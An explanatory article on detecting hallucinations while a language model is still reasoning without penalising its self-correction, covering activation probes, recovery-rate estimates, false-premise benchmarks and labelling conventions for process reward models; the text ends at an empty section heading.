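# Detecting hallucinations during language model generation without penalising self-correction

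## What an online monitor does and why self-correction complicates it

Online hallucination detection means finding false or unsupported statements in a language model's output while the model is still producing it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the user's request and everything the model has written so far. A wrong number in the third sentence therefore becomes part of the input for the fourth. The model may build on that number, ignore it, or correct it later.

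Definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as content that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, counts any content that lacks support in whatever the task takes as its reference. Under the survey's definition, even a true sentence is a hallucination if the task was to answer from a particular document that does not support it. The broad sense suits reasoning better because it covers any statement that is false or unsupported by its sources or premises, including invalid reasoning steps. An incorrect multiplication, for example, is neither an invented fact nor a misreported source.

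### Reading a stream

Systems such as SAFE and FActScore check for hallucinations after the full answer has been written. They split the answer into separate claims, search for evidence and judge each claim against what they find. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and further model calls. That is too slow to run during generation, so anyone reading the answer as it is generated sees a false sentence long before the check is finished.

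An online monitor scores the unfinished text after every token or sentence and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It has to work causally, using only what the model has already written, so it must judge the third sentence without the sixth, which someone checking the finished answer could use. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) formalises this. The onset θ is the index of the first hallucinated token, or infinity if there is none. The monitor raises its alarm at token τ, and whether it has done so by token t may depend only on the features of tokens 1 to t. An alarm before the onset is a false alarm, and the detection delay for an alarm after the onset is τ − θ.

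Some monitors read only the text. Others read the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token at each of its layers. A small classifier trained on activations goes by the name of a probe. In its simplest form, the one Obeso and colleagues use, the probe gives token i the score

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the activation at a chosen layer, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute h_i anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of generation.

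Much of the text worth monitoring is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers divide this reasoning into steps. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step, and its chains from three models averaged between 18 and 32 steps. A prefix is everything from the start of the chain up to a given step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. Developers use process reward models to choose among candidate solutions and to steer training.

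### An eight-step example

Take an invented problem. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 30 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get? The answer is 23, and a model might reach it like this:

| Step | What the model writes | State of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 14 boxes of 12 pencils, so the total is 14 × 12. | Sound |
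| 2 | 14 × 12 is 14 × 10 plus 14 × 2. | Sound |
| 3 | That is 140 plus 24, which makes 164. | Error: 14 × 2 is 28 |
| 4 | After giving away 30, the school has 134 left. | Built on the error |
| 5 | 134 ÷ 6 is about 22.3 pencils per class. | Built on the error |
| 6 | A class can't get a third of a pencil. 14 × 2 is 28, so the total is 168. | Corrected |
| 7 | 168 − 30 is 138. | Sound |
| 8 | 138 ÷ 6 is 23, so each class gets 23 pencils. | Correct answer |

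The error's onset is at step 3. Steps 4 and 5 introduce no new error, since 164 − 30 is 134. Their results are wrong only because they build on the wrong total, which is why labelling schemes often mark the step and the prefix separately. Step 6 is self-correction because the model found the error without outside help. From there on, the wrong total affects nothing, so the chain has recovered.

A monitor that never misjudges a step would raise its alarm as soon as the model finishes step 3. If the alarm ends the generation, the model never writes steps 4 to 8 and the user never gets the correct answer, 23, even though the monitor was right about step 3.

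A monitor that waits until step 8 correctly lets the chain through, but only because the error happened to produce a fraction of a pencil, which prompted the model to look again. Suppose the model had written 22 at step 3 instead of 24. The total becomes 162, the remainder 132, and 132 ÷ 6 is exactly 22, so no fraction appears to prompt a second look. The model might even check that 6 × 22 + 30 is 162 and answer 22 with complete confidence. Waiting would then leave the error unflagged for five steps with no benefit. At step 3 the two chains are nearly identical, and the monitor cannot tell from the text so far which one it is watching.

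Real chains can take the same course. In one that Lu and colleagues print, a model has to work out when the author of "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identified Descartes, but at step 15 it became confused about whether he was born in France or the Netherlands, and it went on to invent a town. At step 22 it dropped the question of his birthplace and correctly gave his dates as 1596 to 1650. The monitor's score for the prefix was 0.22 just before the confusion, rose to 0.46 at step 15 and 0.77 at step 16, and peaked near 0.88. It was still 0.71 at the last step. With the alarm threshold of 0.5 that Lu and colleagues use, the alarm would have come at step 16 and would still have been on when the model gave the correct answer.

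Lu and colleagues illustrate a persistent error with a puzzle about the finishing order of five golfers. The model contradicts itself repeatedly from step 24 to step 50, then answers that Mya came second-to-last. They mark this answer wrong, but the puzzle as printed gives Mya's second-to-last finish as a premise, so the answer seems to be right and the answer key mistaken. The reasoning is incoherent either way, so a right answer is weak evidence that a model corrected anything. *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants false premises in prompts, classifies responses by whether the model accepts, works around or corrects the premise, separately from whether the answer is correct.

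### The two costs

Someone designing a monitor has to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from reacting. While an error stands undetected, the model builds on it and somebody may read it. But if the monitor responds to errors the model would have corrected, it loses or marks down good outcomes.

The evidence so far suggests that models do not reliably catch their own mistakes, which makes it risky to wait for them to do so. The 18 models in *PHRBench* explicitly corrected the false premise in about 2% to 39% of responses, depending on the model. In one condition of *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four models turned back from an erroneous prefix in roughly 5% to 25% of continuations when the prompt did not push them to rethink. Neither experiment measures how often a model recovers from a mistake it has just made in its own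 reasoning, so the figures are only a loose guide to that rate, but they are low enough to rule out waiting as a default policy.

Interrupting a model when it is wrong can also prevent it from reaching the right answer. Early-exit methods save computation by stopping a reasoning model once its provisional answer looks settled. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares chains stopped at a wrong provisional answer with the same chains left to run. Of the stopped chains, 42.4% would have gone on to the right answer when the stopping signal was the model's confidence, and 54.8% when it was the consistency of successive answers. These methods detect stability rather than errors, so the proportion could differ for a monitor that fires on detected errors.

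A monitor that never stops generation can still do damage if its scores decide which solutions a system keeps. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) gave three process reward models two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no wrong steps and one in which the model had made an error and corrected it. The reward models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the self-corrected ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. The usual labelling method stops at the first wrong step and assumes that everything after it is also wrong, which was reasonable for short chains written by models that rarely corrected themselves. A reward model trained on such data is unlikely to treat step 6 of the pencil problem as an improvement.

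How much is lost depends on what happens after the alarm. Ending the generation loses the whole solution. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), when a check on a mathematical claim fails, the monitor interrupts the model, removes any text after the faulty step, adds a short note about the mistake and lets the model continue. On the pencil problem, this approach might lose only a step or two and still arrive at 23.

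### Right about the step, wrong about the outcome

Every detector faces a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound statements, because the detector cannot perfectly distinguish the two. A better signal eases this trade-off, but the difficulty with self-correction remains even when the signal is perfect.

Suppose that 100 chains each contain an error at step 3 and that the monitor detects all 100. If allowed to continue, the model would correct 40 of them and reach the right answer. Stopping every chain prevents 60 wrong answers but loses 40 right ones, while letting every chain run keeps all 100. Better error detection at step 3 cannot improve either result, because the monitor already catches every error there. To do better, it would have to predict which errors the model will go on to correct.

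A little algebra makes the dependence plain. Let r be the probability that the model will correct the error and finish well. Let L be the loss from stopping a chain that would have ended well, W the harm from an error that survives to the end, and D the harm that an error does before the model corrects it. Stopping has an expected cost of rL, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − r)W + rD. So stopping is the better choice when

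(1 − r)W + rD > rL

If L and W are equal and D is zero, this reduces to r < ½. The monitor should stop the chains in the example above, where r is 0.4, and should leave them alone if the model corrects itself 70% of the time. Its reading of step 3 is the same in both cases. (The sum assumes that stopping costs nothing when the chain would have failed anyway, and that the monitor has no option between stopping and waiting. Real systems do have such options.)

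This also makes "false alarm" ambiguous. The alarm at step 3 is correct if it is judged by whether that step contains an error, but false if it is judged by whether the chain ends well. Two teams could therefore report very different false-alarm rates for the same monitor on the same chains without either miscounting.

### Hidden reasoning and visible text

The harm an error does before its correction, D, depends heavily on who can see the text. Yu and colleagues write that a provider may disclose the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or no reasoning at all. They add that displayed reasoning is itself generated text and not necessarily a transcript of the computation behind the answer.

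If the pencil calculation stays hidden and the user sees only step 8, the slip at step 3 misleads nobody. It wastes the computation spent on steps 3 to 6, and D is close to zero. The model mainly needs to correct the error before it answers, so a monitor can wait a while, provided it can still step in before the answer goes out.

A user who reads the text as it appears, however, sees a total of 164 and may copy it down or stop reading before step 6. Itkin notes that even a lag of ten tokens between onset and alarm is long enough for the user to have seen something false. Obeso and colleagues focus on this kind of output, in particular long answers to medical and legal questions, where a fabricated citation or date can do harm by itself. A later correction helps only readers who reach it and connect it with what they read earlier. For visible text, then, D may be large enough to justify an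 early alarm even when the model is quite likely to correct itself.

An error can also do harm before the answer arrives, even when the reasoning is hidden. Yu and colleagues point out that agents, models that act through software tools, may store what they generate in memory or act on it. If the model in the pencil problem had been able to order supplies and had done so at step 4 using the wrong total, the correction at step 6 would have fixed the arithmetic but not changed the order.

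## Estimating how often a model corrects its own errors

How long a monitor should wait depends on r, the probability that the model will correct an error and still finish well. This probability varies with the model, the task and the kind of error, so a team building a monitor has to measure it on the kind of text the monitor will check. The team also has to measure r again for each new version of the model, especially if training has rewarded correction.

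### Letting flagged chains run

The measurement needs a monitor that records its alarms but does nothing about them. Every chain runs to its end, and a reader then goes back to each alarm. The reader first checks that the flagged step really contains an error, because a false alarm on a sound step would otherwise pass for a recovery. For each real error, the reader then decides what became of it:

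- **Revised:** the model explicitly rejected the error and continued from a corrected version, as at step 6 of the pencil problem.
- **Irrelevant:** the model dropped the line of reasoning that contained the error, or the answer never depended on it. Descartes's birthplace is an example.
- **Persisted:** later steps or the final answer still rest on the error.

Revised errors and irrelevant errors both count as recoveries. Chains that reach a length limit with the error still uncorrected need a separate count, because nobody knows how they would have ended.

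The reader also marks the final answer, because a model can fix one mistake and then make another. Here are some invented results for 200 errors, each in its own chain:

| What became of the error | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Irrelevant | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Persisted | 14 | 96 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model revised 30% of the errors, recovered from 45% and answered correctly in 40% of the chains. r is the share of chains that both recovered and reached the correct answer, which was 66 chains, or 33%. Counting correct answers alone would have overestimated r at 40%, because 14 chains reached the correct answer without recovering from the error. That can happen when a second mistake cancels out the first, or when the model guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question.

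With n errors, the 95% margin on an estimate of r is roughly 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For 66 out of 200, that is about 6.5 percentage points. At the same rate, a sample of 50 would give a margin of about 13 points. A team that wants separate rates for arithmetic slips and invented citations needs a reasonably large sample of each.

The recovery rate can also depend on how long an error has lasted. Suppose that 60 of the 90 recoveries came within three steps, and that the model later recovered from 30 of the remaining 140 errors, or 21%. In this example, an error that has lasted three steps is much less likely to be corrected than a new one.

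Running each chain once gives only an average recovery rate. An average of 50% could mean that the model has an even chance of recovering from every error, or that it always recovers from half of them and never from the rest. In the second case, a monitor could in principle learn to distinguish the two kinds of error, but in the first, recovery is random and the monitor can't predict it. To find out which case applies, the team can cut each chain just after the error and let the model continue from there 10 or 20 times.

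These rates describe only the errors that the monitor catches. Both the monitor and the model may miss subtler errors, so a claim about the model in general also requires searching a sample of unflagged chains.

### What models do with a planted error

*PHRBench* makes a similar three-way count on a large scale, but with planted errors. It uses 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and code generation from eight existing benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote one true statement for each question, plus ten false ones if it was a science question or three if it was a coding problem. Each prompt places one of these statements before the question as a premise. People reviewed all the statements and Gemini 3 Pro checked them again. The result was 3,900 prompts with a false premise.

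The false premises come in three types. A rule contradiction conflicts with an established fact, for example by calling the gene c-erbB1 a tumour suppressor. A state distortion could be true elsewhere but is wrong for the given problem. One coding prompt states that the inputs will always arrive in ascending order, although an example in the same problem lists them in descending order. Pseudoscientific premises rely on discredited theories, such as waves travelling through the ether.

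Each of the 18 models answered every prompt ten times. A response counts as compliance if it reasons from the premise as though it were valid, even after voicing doubt. It counts as avoidance if it neither uses the premise nor corrects it, and as heuristic correction if it identifies the premise as false, supplies a correct fact and reasons from that fact. People labelled some of the responses and a language model labelled the rest. People also checked a sample of the language model's labels and judged 95% of them correct.

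The last column below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when a false premise replaces a true one.

| Model | Compliance (%) | Avoidance (%) | Correction (%) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33 | 28 | 39 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39 | 31 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 | 34 | 26 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 27 | 26 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 36 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 19 | 9.1 |
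| Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | 42 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 39 | 13 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 46 | 13 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 28 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 43 | 12 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 60 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43 | 49 | 7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 61 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 69 | 6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 55 | 4 | 16.9 |
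| GLM-4-9B | 20 | 78 | 2 | 9.9 |

Correction was the most common response in only one of the 18 models, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The newest model, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Within a model family, correction becomes more common with size. The rate rose from 8% to 26% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, from 26% to 39% in Qwen3 and from 13% to 19% in Llama 3.1. But the larger models also lost more accuracy, which *PHRBench* calls a "strong-model trap". That loss doesn't reflect only harm from the false premise, because the baseline prompts contain a true and possibly helpful statement, and a model that gets more questions right has more correct answers to lose.

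Differences between model families don't follow size or general ability. GPT-5.2 corrected the premise less often than Mistral-7B, a far weaker model. This may be partly because GPT-5.2 gave the shortest replies, about 45 tokens on average, and a model that detects a false premise without mentioning it counts as avoiding it. But silent correction can't fully explain this, since GPT-5.2 also lost the most accuracy.

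The effect on accuracy also depended on the type of premise. In the three science subjects, state distortions lowered the models' accuracy by 9.4 points on average, rule contradictions by 7.4 and pseudoscience by only 1.8. Accuracy fell most when the premise would have been plausible in some other problem.

These results also show that a right answer is weak evidence that a model corrected the false premise. GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 44.7% of its responses to false-premise prompts but corrected the premise in only 3.7%. Even if every correction led to a right answer, more than nine in ten of its right answers came without one. Models can also correct the premise and still answer wrongly. Qwen3-235B-A22B corrected the premise in 39.1% of responses but also answered correctly in only 24.9%, so more than a third of its corrections ended in a wrong answer. In one printed example, a model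 rejects the false claim that dry heat kills microbes by freezing their fluids, then chooses protein coagulation, while the answer key lists oxidation. Eleven of the 18 models both corrected the premise and answered correctly in fewer than 10% of responses.

The text of successful corrections differs from that of other responses. The researchers ran every response through a fixed model, Qwen2.5-7B, one sentence at a time and counted how often its next-token prediction shifted sharply. This happened at an average of 68% of sentence boundaries in successful corrections and 24% in other responses. The 68% figure calls for some caution because six of the 18 models have exactly the same value, 98.0%, which is odd for separate averages.

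### Predicting recovery before generation

The researchers also tried to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model would correct the premise and reach the right answer. Their predictor, an ensemble of small decision trees, uses 24 features of the prompt. GPT-4o rates nine of them, such as how plainly the premise breaks a rule, and fixed formulas compute the other 15, such as the prompt's length. On 647 test prompts built from questions not used in training, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure.

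The predictor's accuracy of 86.3% is less impressive than it sounds. Of the prompts it picked out, 73.8% were successes, and it found 52.4% of all successes. Together these figures imply that about a fifth of the test prompts were successes, so a predictor that always said "no" would have been right about 79% of the time. (The paper's F1 score, which combines the 73.8% and the 52.4%, should be about 0.61, but the paper gives 0.531. At least one of the numbers must be wrong.)

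Prompt length was the strongest feature, at about a fifth of the total contribution, so the predictor may have partly learned which questions are easy for models. Its input also identifies which sentence is false, but the model's own error doesn't exist before generation. A monitor could therefore use a predictor like this only after it had found an error.

### Planted errors and a model's own

*PHRBench* plants false premises in the user's prompt, and models sometimes treat them as rules of the exercise. In one example, the user claims that a wave's period doesn't depend on its frequency, then asks for the period of a 10 Hz wave. The model works out the right answer, 0.1 seconds, and notes that the premise contradicts it, but chooses "None of these" because it takes the premise as "assumed true". The benchmark counts this as compliance, although the model found the error. The model might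 well have corrected the same statement in its own reasoning, where it would have had no user to defer to. To the extent that models defer in this way, the correction rates in *PHRBench* underestimate r.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Each planted premise contains one substantive error that a reviewer could identify. A model's own error may come from a gap in its knowledge, which can also stop it from noticing the error. The benchmark also uses false statements about a subject or task rather than arithmetic slips. Those slips are common in reasoning chains, and a model can often check them in a line or two.

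It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for setting r. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* is a little closer to the real case because it puts the error in the prefix that the model continues. A direct test would collect a model's natural errors, insert the same statements in the prompts of fresh runs and compare the two recovery rates.

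### Why errors persist

Researchers were studying how well models recognise and correct their own errors before reasoning models existed. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked questions that models tended to answer with "yes" or "no" before giving any reasoning. When the first word was wrong, the models made up false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

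Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for the cause inside a model. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 short prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For instance, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes with Yangon. Correct and hallucinated completions almost always diverged at the first token.

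Akarlar then copied activations from one run into another run of the same prompt, a technique called activation patching, and let the model carry on. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts:

| Intervention | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated activation into a correct run | 87.5% became hallucinated | 68.5% |
| Correct activation into a hallucinated run | 33.3% became correct | 16.0% |

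For comparison, fresh samples with no patch were correct 10.4% of the time, and a patch from a correct run of a different prompt repaired 12.5% of hallucinated runs. The repair rate peaked at the first step after the runs diverged and had fallen to 12.5% two steps later. Corruption worked about equally well at every step.

Akarlar concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily but needs sustained intervention to stop. The asymmetry may be real, but the experiment exaggerates it. It has controls only for repair, so we can't tell how often an arbitrary disturbance would have corrupted a correct run. And if fresh samples were correct only 10.4% of the time, most output for these prompts was wrong without any intervention, which makes corruption look easier than repair.

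The evidence for patching over several steps is weaker. Patching layer 20 for four steps in a row raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, but a single patch at layer 24 did just as well. A single patch at layer 20, apparently the same one each time, repaired 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of runs in different parts of the experiment, so most of the gain from patching for longer could be noise.

Patching also leaves the wrong first token in the text, so the model has to continue from it. A reasoning model that makes a mistake has to continue from it too, but it has room to write "wait" and start again. Short completions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of how often reasoning models do this, and Akarlar acknowledges that larger or instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

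A probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted how often each prompt would lead to hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776. But there was no useful correlation among prompts about invented entities (−0.05) or among those with false premises (−0.20), and the 0.45 among factual questions came from only 14 prompts. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt. This may also explain some of the success of the predictor in *PHRBench*.

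A model also needs some reason to recheck its work, such as the fraction of a pencil in the pencil problem. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence available in 90 clinical cases by removing key findings, delaying them until a later turn of the conversation, inserting a contradiction, or combining these changes. It tested three leading models on each of three tracks: text, images and agent tasks. A judge model identified unsupported claims and recorded what happened to them.

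The models did worst when missing and late evidence were combined. The share of unsupported claims that came up again in later turns rose in all nine pairings of model and track, from between 5% and 25% in the unaltered cases to between 20% and 39%. The models made only slightly more unsupported claims, an increase of at most seven percentage points, but they were more likely to keep them. In the unaltered cases, they always withdrew or revised an unsupported claim when a contradiction exposed it. With missing and late evidence, they did so only 33% to 78% of the time in eight of the nine pairings.

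Adding an explicit contradiction to the missing and late evidence made withdrawals more common in all eight of those pairings and reduced the number of claims that came up again in seven of the nine. This suggests that r will be higher for tasks that often produce contradictions on their own, such as arithmetic, than for errors like an invented citation, which may be consistent with the surrounding text.

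The exact percentages are uncertain. The image track had only 15 cases, and the withdrawal rate counts only claims that a contradiction had exposed, which may be very few. Ding and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human ratings on 440 answers and found only fair agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect). That check covered general answer quality, not the tracking of unsupported claims. New evidence also arrived between turns, so some of the withdrawals relied on outside information and were not strictly self-correction.

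### Whether reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models often keep checking after they have reached an answer, and the evidence on what this achieves seems to conflict. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical datasets and found that this checking rarely changed the first answer. This suggests that a monitor gains little by waiting once an answer has appeared. However, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that about half of the chains that were stopped at a wrong provisional answer would have reached the right one if they had continued.

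Both findings can be true because their percentages have different denominators. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 problems right at first, then spoil one right answer and repair eight wrong ones when it reflects. Reflection leaves 91 of the 100 first answers unchanged, so it looks almost useless, but it repairs 40% of the 20 wrong ones. The 40% is the relevant figure for a monitor that raises alarms on errors.

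Neither measurement gives r directly. The early-exit figure covers only answers that already looked settled. Counting from the first answer leaves out every error the model makes and corrects before reaching it, although an online monitor would already have processed those errors.

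## Deciding what counts as an error and labelling it

Training and testing a monitor both require chains in which annotators have marked where the errors occur. The monitor learns to flag whatever the annotators marked as errors, and its alarms are then scored against the same kind of labels. When a model corrects itself, reasonable annotators can disagree about how to label most of the chain, because they may interpret the labelling question differently.

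### Four sets of labels for one chain

In the pencil problem, the model wrote a wrong total at step 3, built on it at steps 4 and 5, corrected it at step 6 and reached the right answer at step 8. Here are the labels under four conventions, with 1 for an error and 0 for sound reasoning. (Process reward models usually use the opposite numbers, with 1 for a correct step.)

| Convention | Question at each step | Steps 1 to 8 |
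|---|---|---|
| Step label | Does this step introduce an error? | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Recoverable prefix label | Does the reasoning so far rest on an uncorrected error? | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| First-error label | Has there been an error yet? | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Outcome label | Is the final answer wrong? | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The four conventions agree only on steps 1 and 2. First-error labels mark steps 6, 7 and 8 as wrong, although these steps contain the correct total, remainder and answer. A monitor trained on many chains labelled this way learns to treat every step after an error as wrong, so it also flags corrected reasoning.

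Outcome labels have the opposite fault. They mark step 3 as sound because the chain reaches the right answer. In the variant where the model miscalculates 14 × 2 as 22, gets a total of 162 and never corrects the mistake, they mark every step as wrong, including steps 1 and 2, which are the same in both chains. When identical text carries different labels, the usual training loss is lowest if the monitor outputs their average. In the earlier example, where the model corrects 40 of 100 errors at step 3, the monitor learns a score of 0.6. If the model later improves and corrects 90 of them, the score drops to 0.1, and the monitor no longer flags the false statement. Such a score can help someone decide whether to stop a chain, since it estimates how likely the chain is to fail, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

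Recoverable prefix labels avoid both faults, since they rise at step 3 and fall at step 6. Step labels are still useful alongside them because they show exactly where each error begins. On their own, step labels would not show that the total is still wrong at step 4.

### Steps that build on an error

Step 4 contains a valid subtraction but a false conclusion, that the school has 134 pencils left. An annotator who asks whether the step introduces an error will label it 0, as in the table, while one who asks whether the step is false will label it 1. The same applies to step 5. An instruction to "mark the incorrect steps" could mean either question.

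Published labels show the same difficulty. In the chain about Descartes, Lu and colleagues label every step from 15 to 21 as an error, although step 21 correctly concludes that he was born in France. In their chain about the golfers, step 27 has a step label of 0 and a prefix label of 1, so the annotator did distinguish between making an error and building on one in that case.

The labels also depend on how the text is divided into steps. Step 6 of the pencil problem has two sentences. The first, that a class can't get a third of a pencil, is true but corrects nothing, and the second gives the right total. If each sentence is a step, the prefix recovers one step later. Longer steps, however, can mix right and wrong claims. Yang and colleagues found that splitting chains at blank lines broke up connected ideas and produced too many steps to label. They instead had a language model divide about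 2,000 chains by meaning, then fine-tuned a model on the result so that it would write in coherent steps.

### The case for first-error labels

Many process reward models learn from first-error labels, and there is a good argument for them. Once a premise is false, it is hard to say what would make the next step correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that later steps inherit the error and that their individual correctness is therefore ill-defined. They label prefixes rather than steps, and count a prefix as wrong if it contains any error. If y(t) is the label of the first t steps, then

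y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

and the label can never return to zero.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues also note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that correctness may become ambiguous after the first error. Their training objective instead covers only the steps up to and including that error. For the pencil problem, this gives the labels 0 0 1 followed by five blanks. A monitor trained this way is never trained to treat step 6 as wrong, but it also never sees a labelled example of a correction, so its score at step 6 is unpredictable.

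First-error labels also take less work, because the annotator can stop reading at the first mistake and two annotators need only agree on one position. Many benchmarks use them. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists four that ask for the first wrong step, including MR-GSM8K and Big-Bench Mistake. A fifth benchmark, PRMBench, labels every step, but a language model created its errors by altering solutions. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark of mathematical solutions, also asks for the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. A monitor that withdraws its alarm at step 6 scores no better on ProcessBench than one that never does.

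The first-error definition also lets developers train on final answers alone. If a chain is wrong exactly when one of its prefixes is wrong, then training can start from the correctness of the answer and work out which prefixes are responsible. Jia and colleagues combine the prefix scores p_t into a score P for the whole chain:

P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

Prefixes with high error scores get the most weight, and a smaller α increases the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method on the Math-Shepherd dataset, without its step labels, reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The same base model reached 27.8 when trained with Math-Shepherd's own labelling method.

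The chain for the pencil problem doesn't fit this scheme, because it contains an error and still ends with the right answer. Since the answer is right, the whole chain gets the label 0, and the training loss is lowest when every prefix score is zero, including the score at step 3. A method that starts from the first-error principle therefore ends up labelling corrected chains by their outcome. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning violate their assumption. Their main analysis leaves out self-correction, although they say a simple transformation extends the method to it.

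### Labelling what comes after the error

Researchers who study reflective reasoning reply that many later steps are easy to judge. Anyone who can see that 14 × 2 is not 24 can also see that step 6 corrects it. Yang and colleagues turn this into two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier error is also wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the error or begins a new and sound approach. The rules make steps 4 and 5 wrong by definition. On the pencil problem they give the labels 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0, which are the same as the recoverable prefix labels, although Yang and colleagues call them step labels.

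One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides time by distance and gives Briana, who ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 0.625 instead of 1.6. It uses that figure to rank the runners at step 6. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait", but the model repeats the mistake as it rechecks the figures and confirms the wrong ranking. It finds the error only at step 9. The labels mark steps 5 to 8 as wrong and steps 9 to 11 as correct, whereas first-error labels would mark everything from step 5 as wrong. A monitor that treated the word "wait" as a sign of recovery would have withdrawn its alarm at step 7, two steps before the model found the error.

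The annotator was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. It received the problem, the solution and the reference answer, and gave a score and a reason for each step. An extra rule scored the final step by whether the answer matched the reference. People then checked the labels of three models from 2024, accepting a label only if both the score and the reason were acceptable. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The same rules can therefore produce good or poor labels depending on the model that applies them.

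Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1.7 million labelled samples. On their test of individual steps, it reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best of five other reward models. Some of the others accepted too many steps, and some too few. One trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels, accepted 96% of the correct steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were correct. Another, from the developer Skywork, accepted only 35% of the correct steps, though 94% of the steps it accepted were correct. Training labels can't fully explain these differences, because two models trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 99% and 38% of the correct steps. The test also favours the new model, because the annotators who checked the test's labels had learned the same two rules.

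A more controlled comparison gives a less impressive result. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on the same solutions with and without the labels after the first error, then on truncated solutions with enough extra ones to equalise the number of labels. Each reward model then chose the best of 8, 16, 32 or 64 candidate answers. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training labels | MATH500, best of 8 / 16 / 32 / 64 | AIME 2024, best of 8 / 16 / 32 / 64 |
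|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4 / 77.4 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 13.3 / 13.3 / 16.7 / 20.0 |
| The same, with extra solutions | 77.0 / 78.8 / 79.2 / 79.2 | 13.3 / 13.3 / 16.7 / 16.7 |
| All steps | 78.6 / 77.6 / 78.6 / 79.2 | 16.7 / 16.7 / 23.3 / 23.3 |

Labelling later steps gives no consistent advantage on MATH500 when the number of labels is equal. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains there amount to one or two problems. Much of the benefit may come from getting more labels out of each solution. Choosing among finished solutions also doesn't test whether a score falls at the right moment, which matters most for an online monitor. The case for recoverable labels therefore depends more on what they mean than on these results.

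### Labels from sampled continuations

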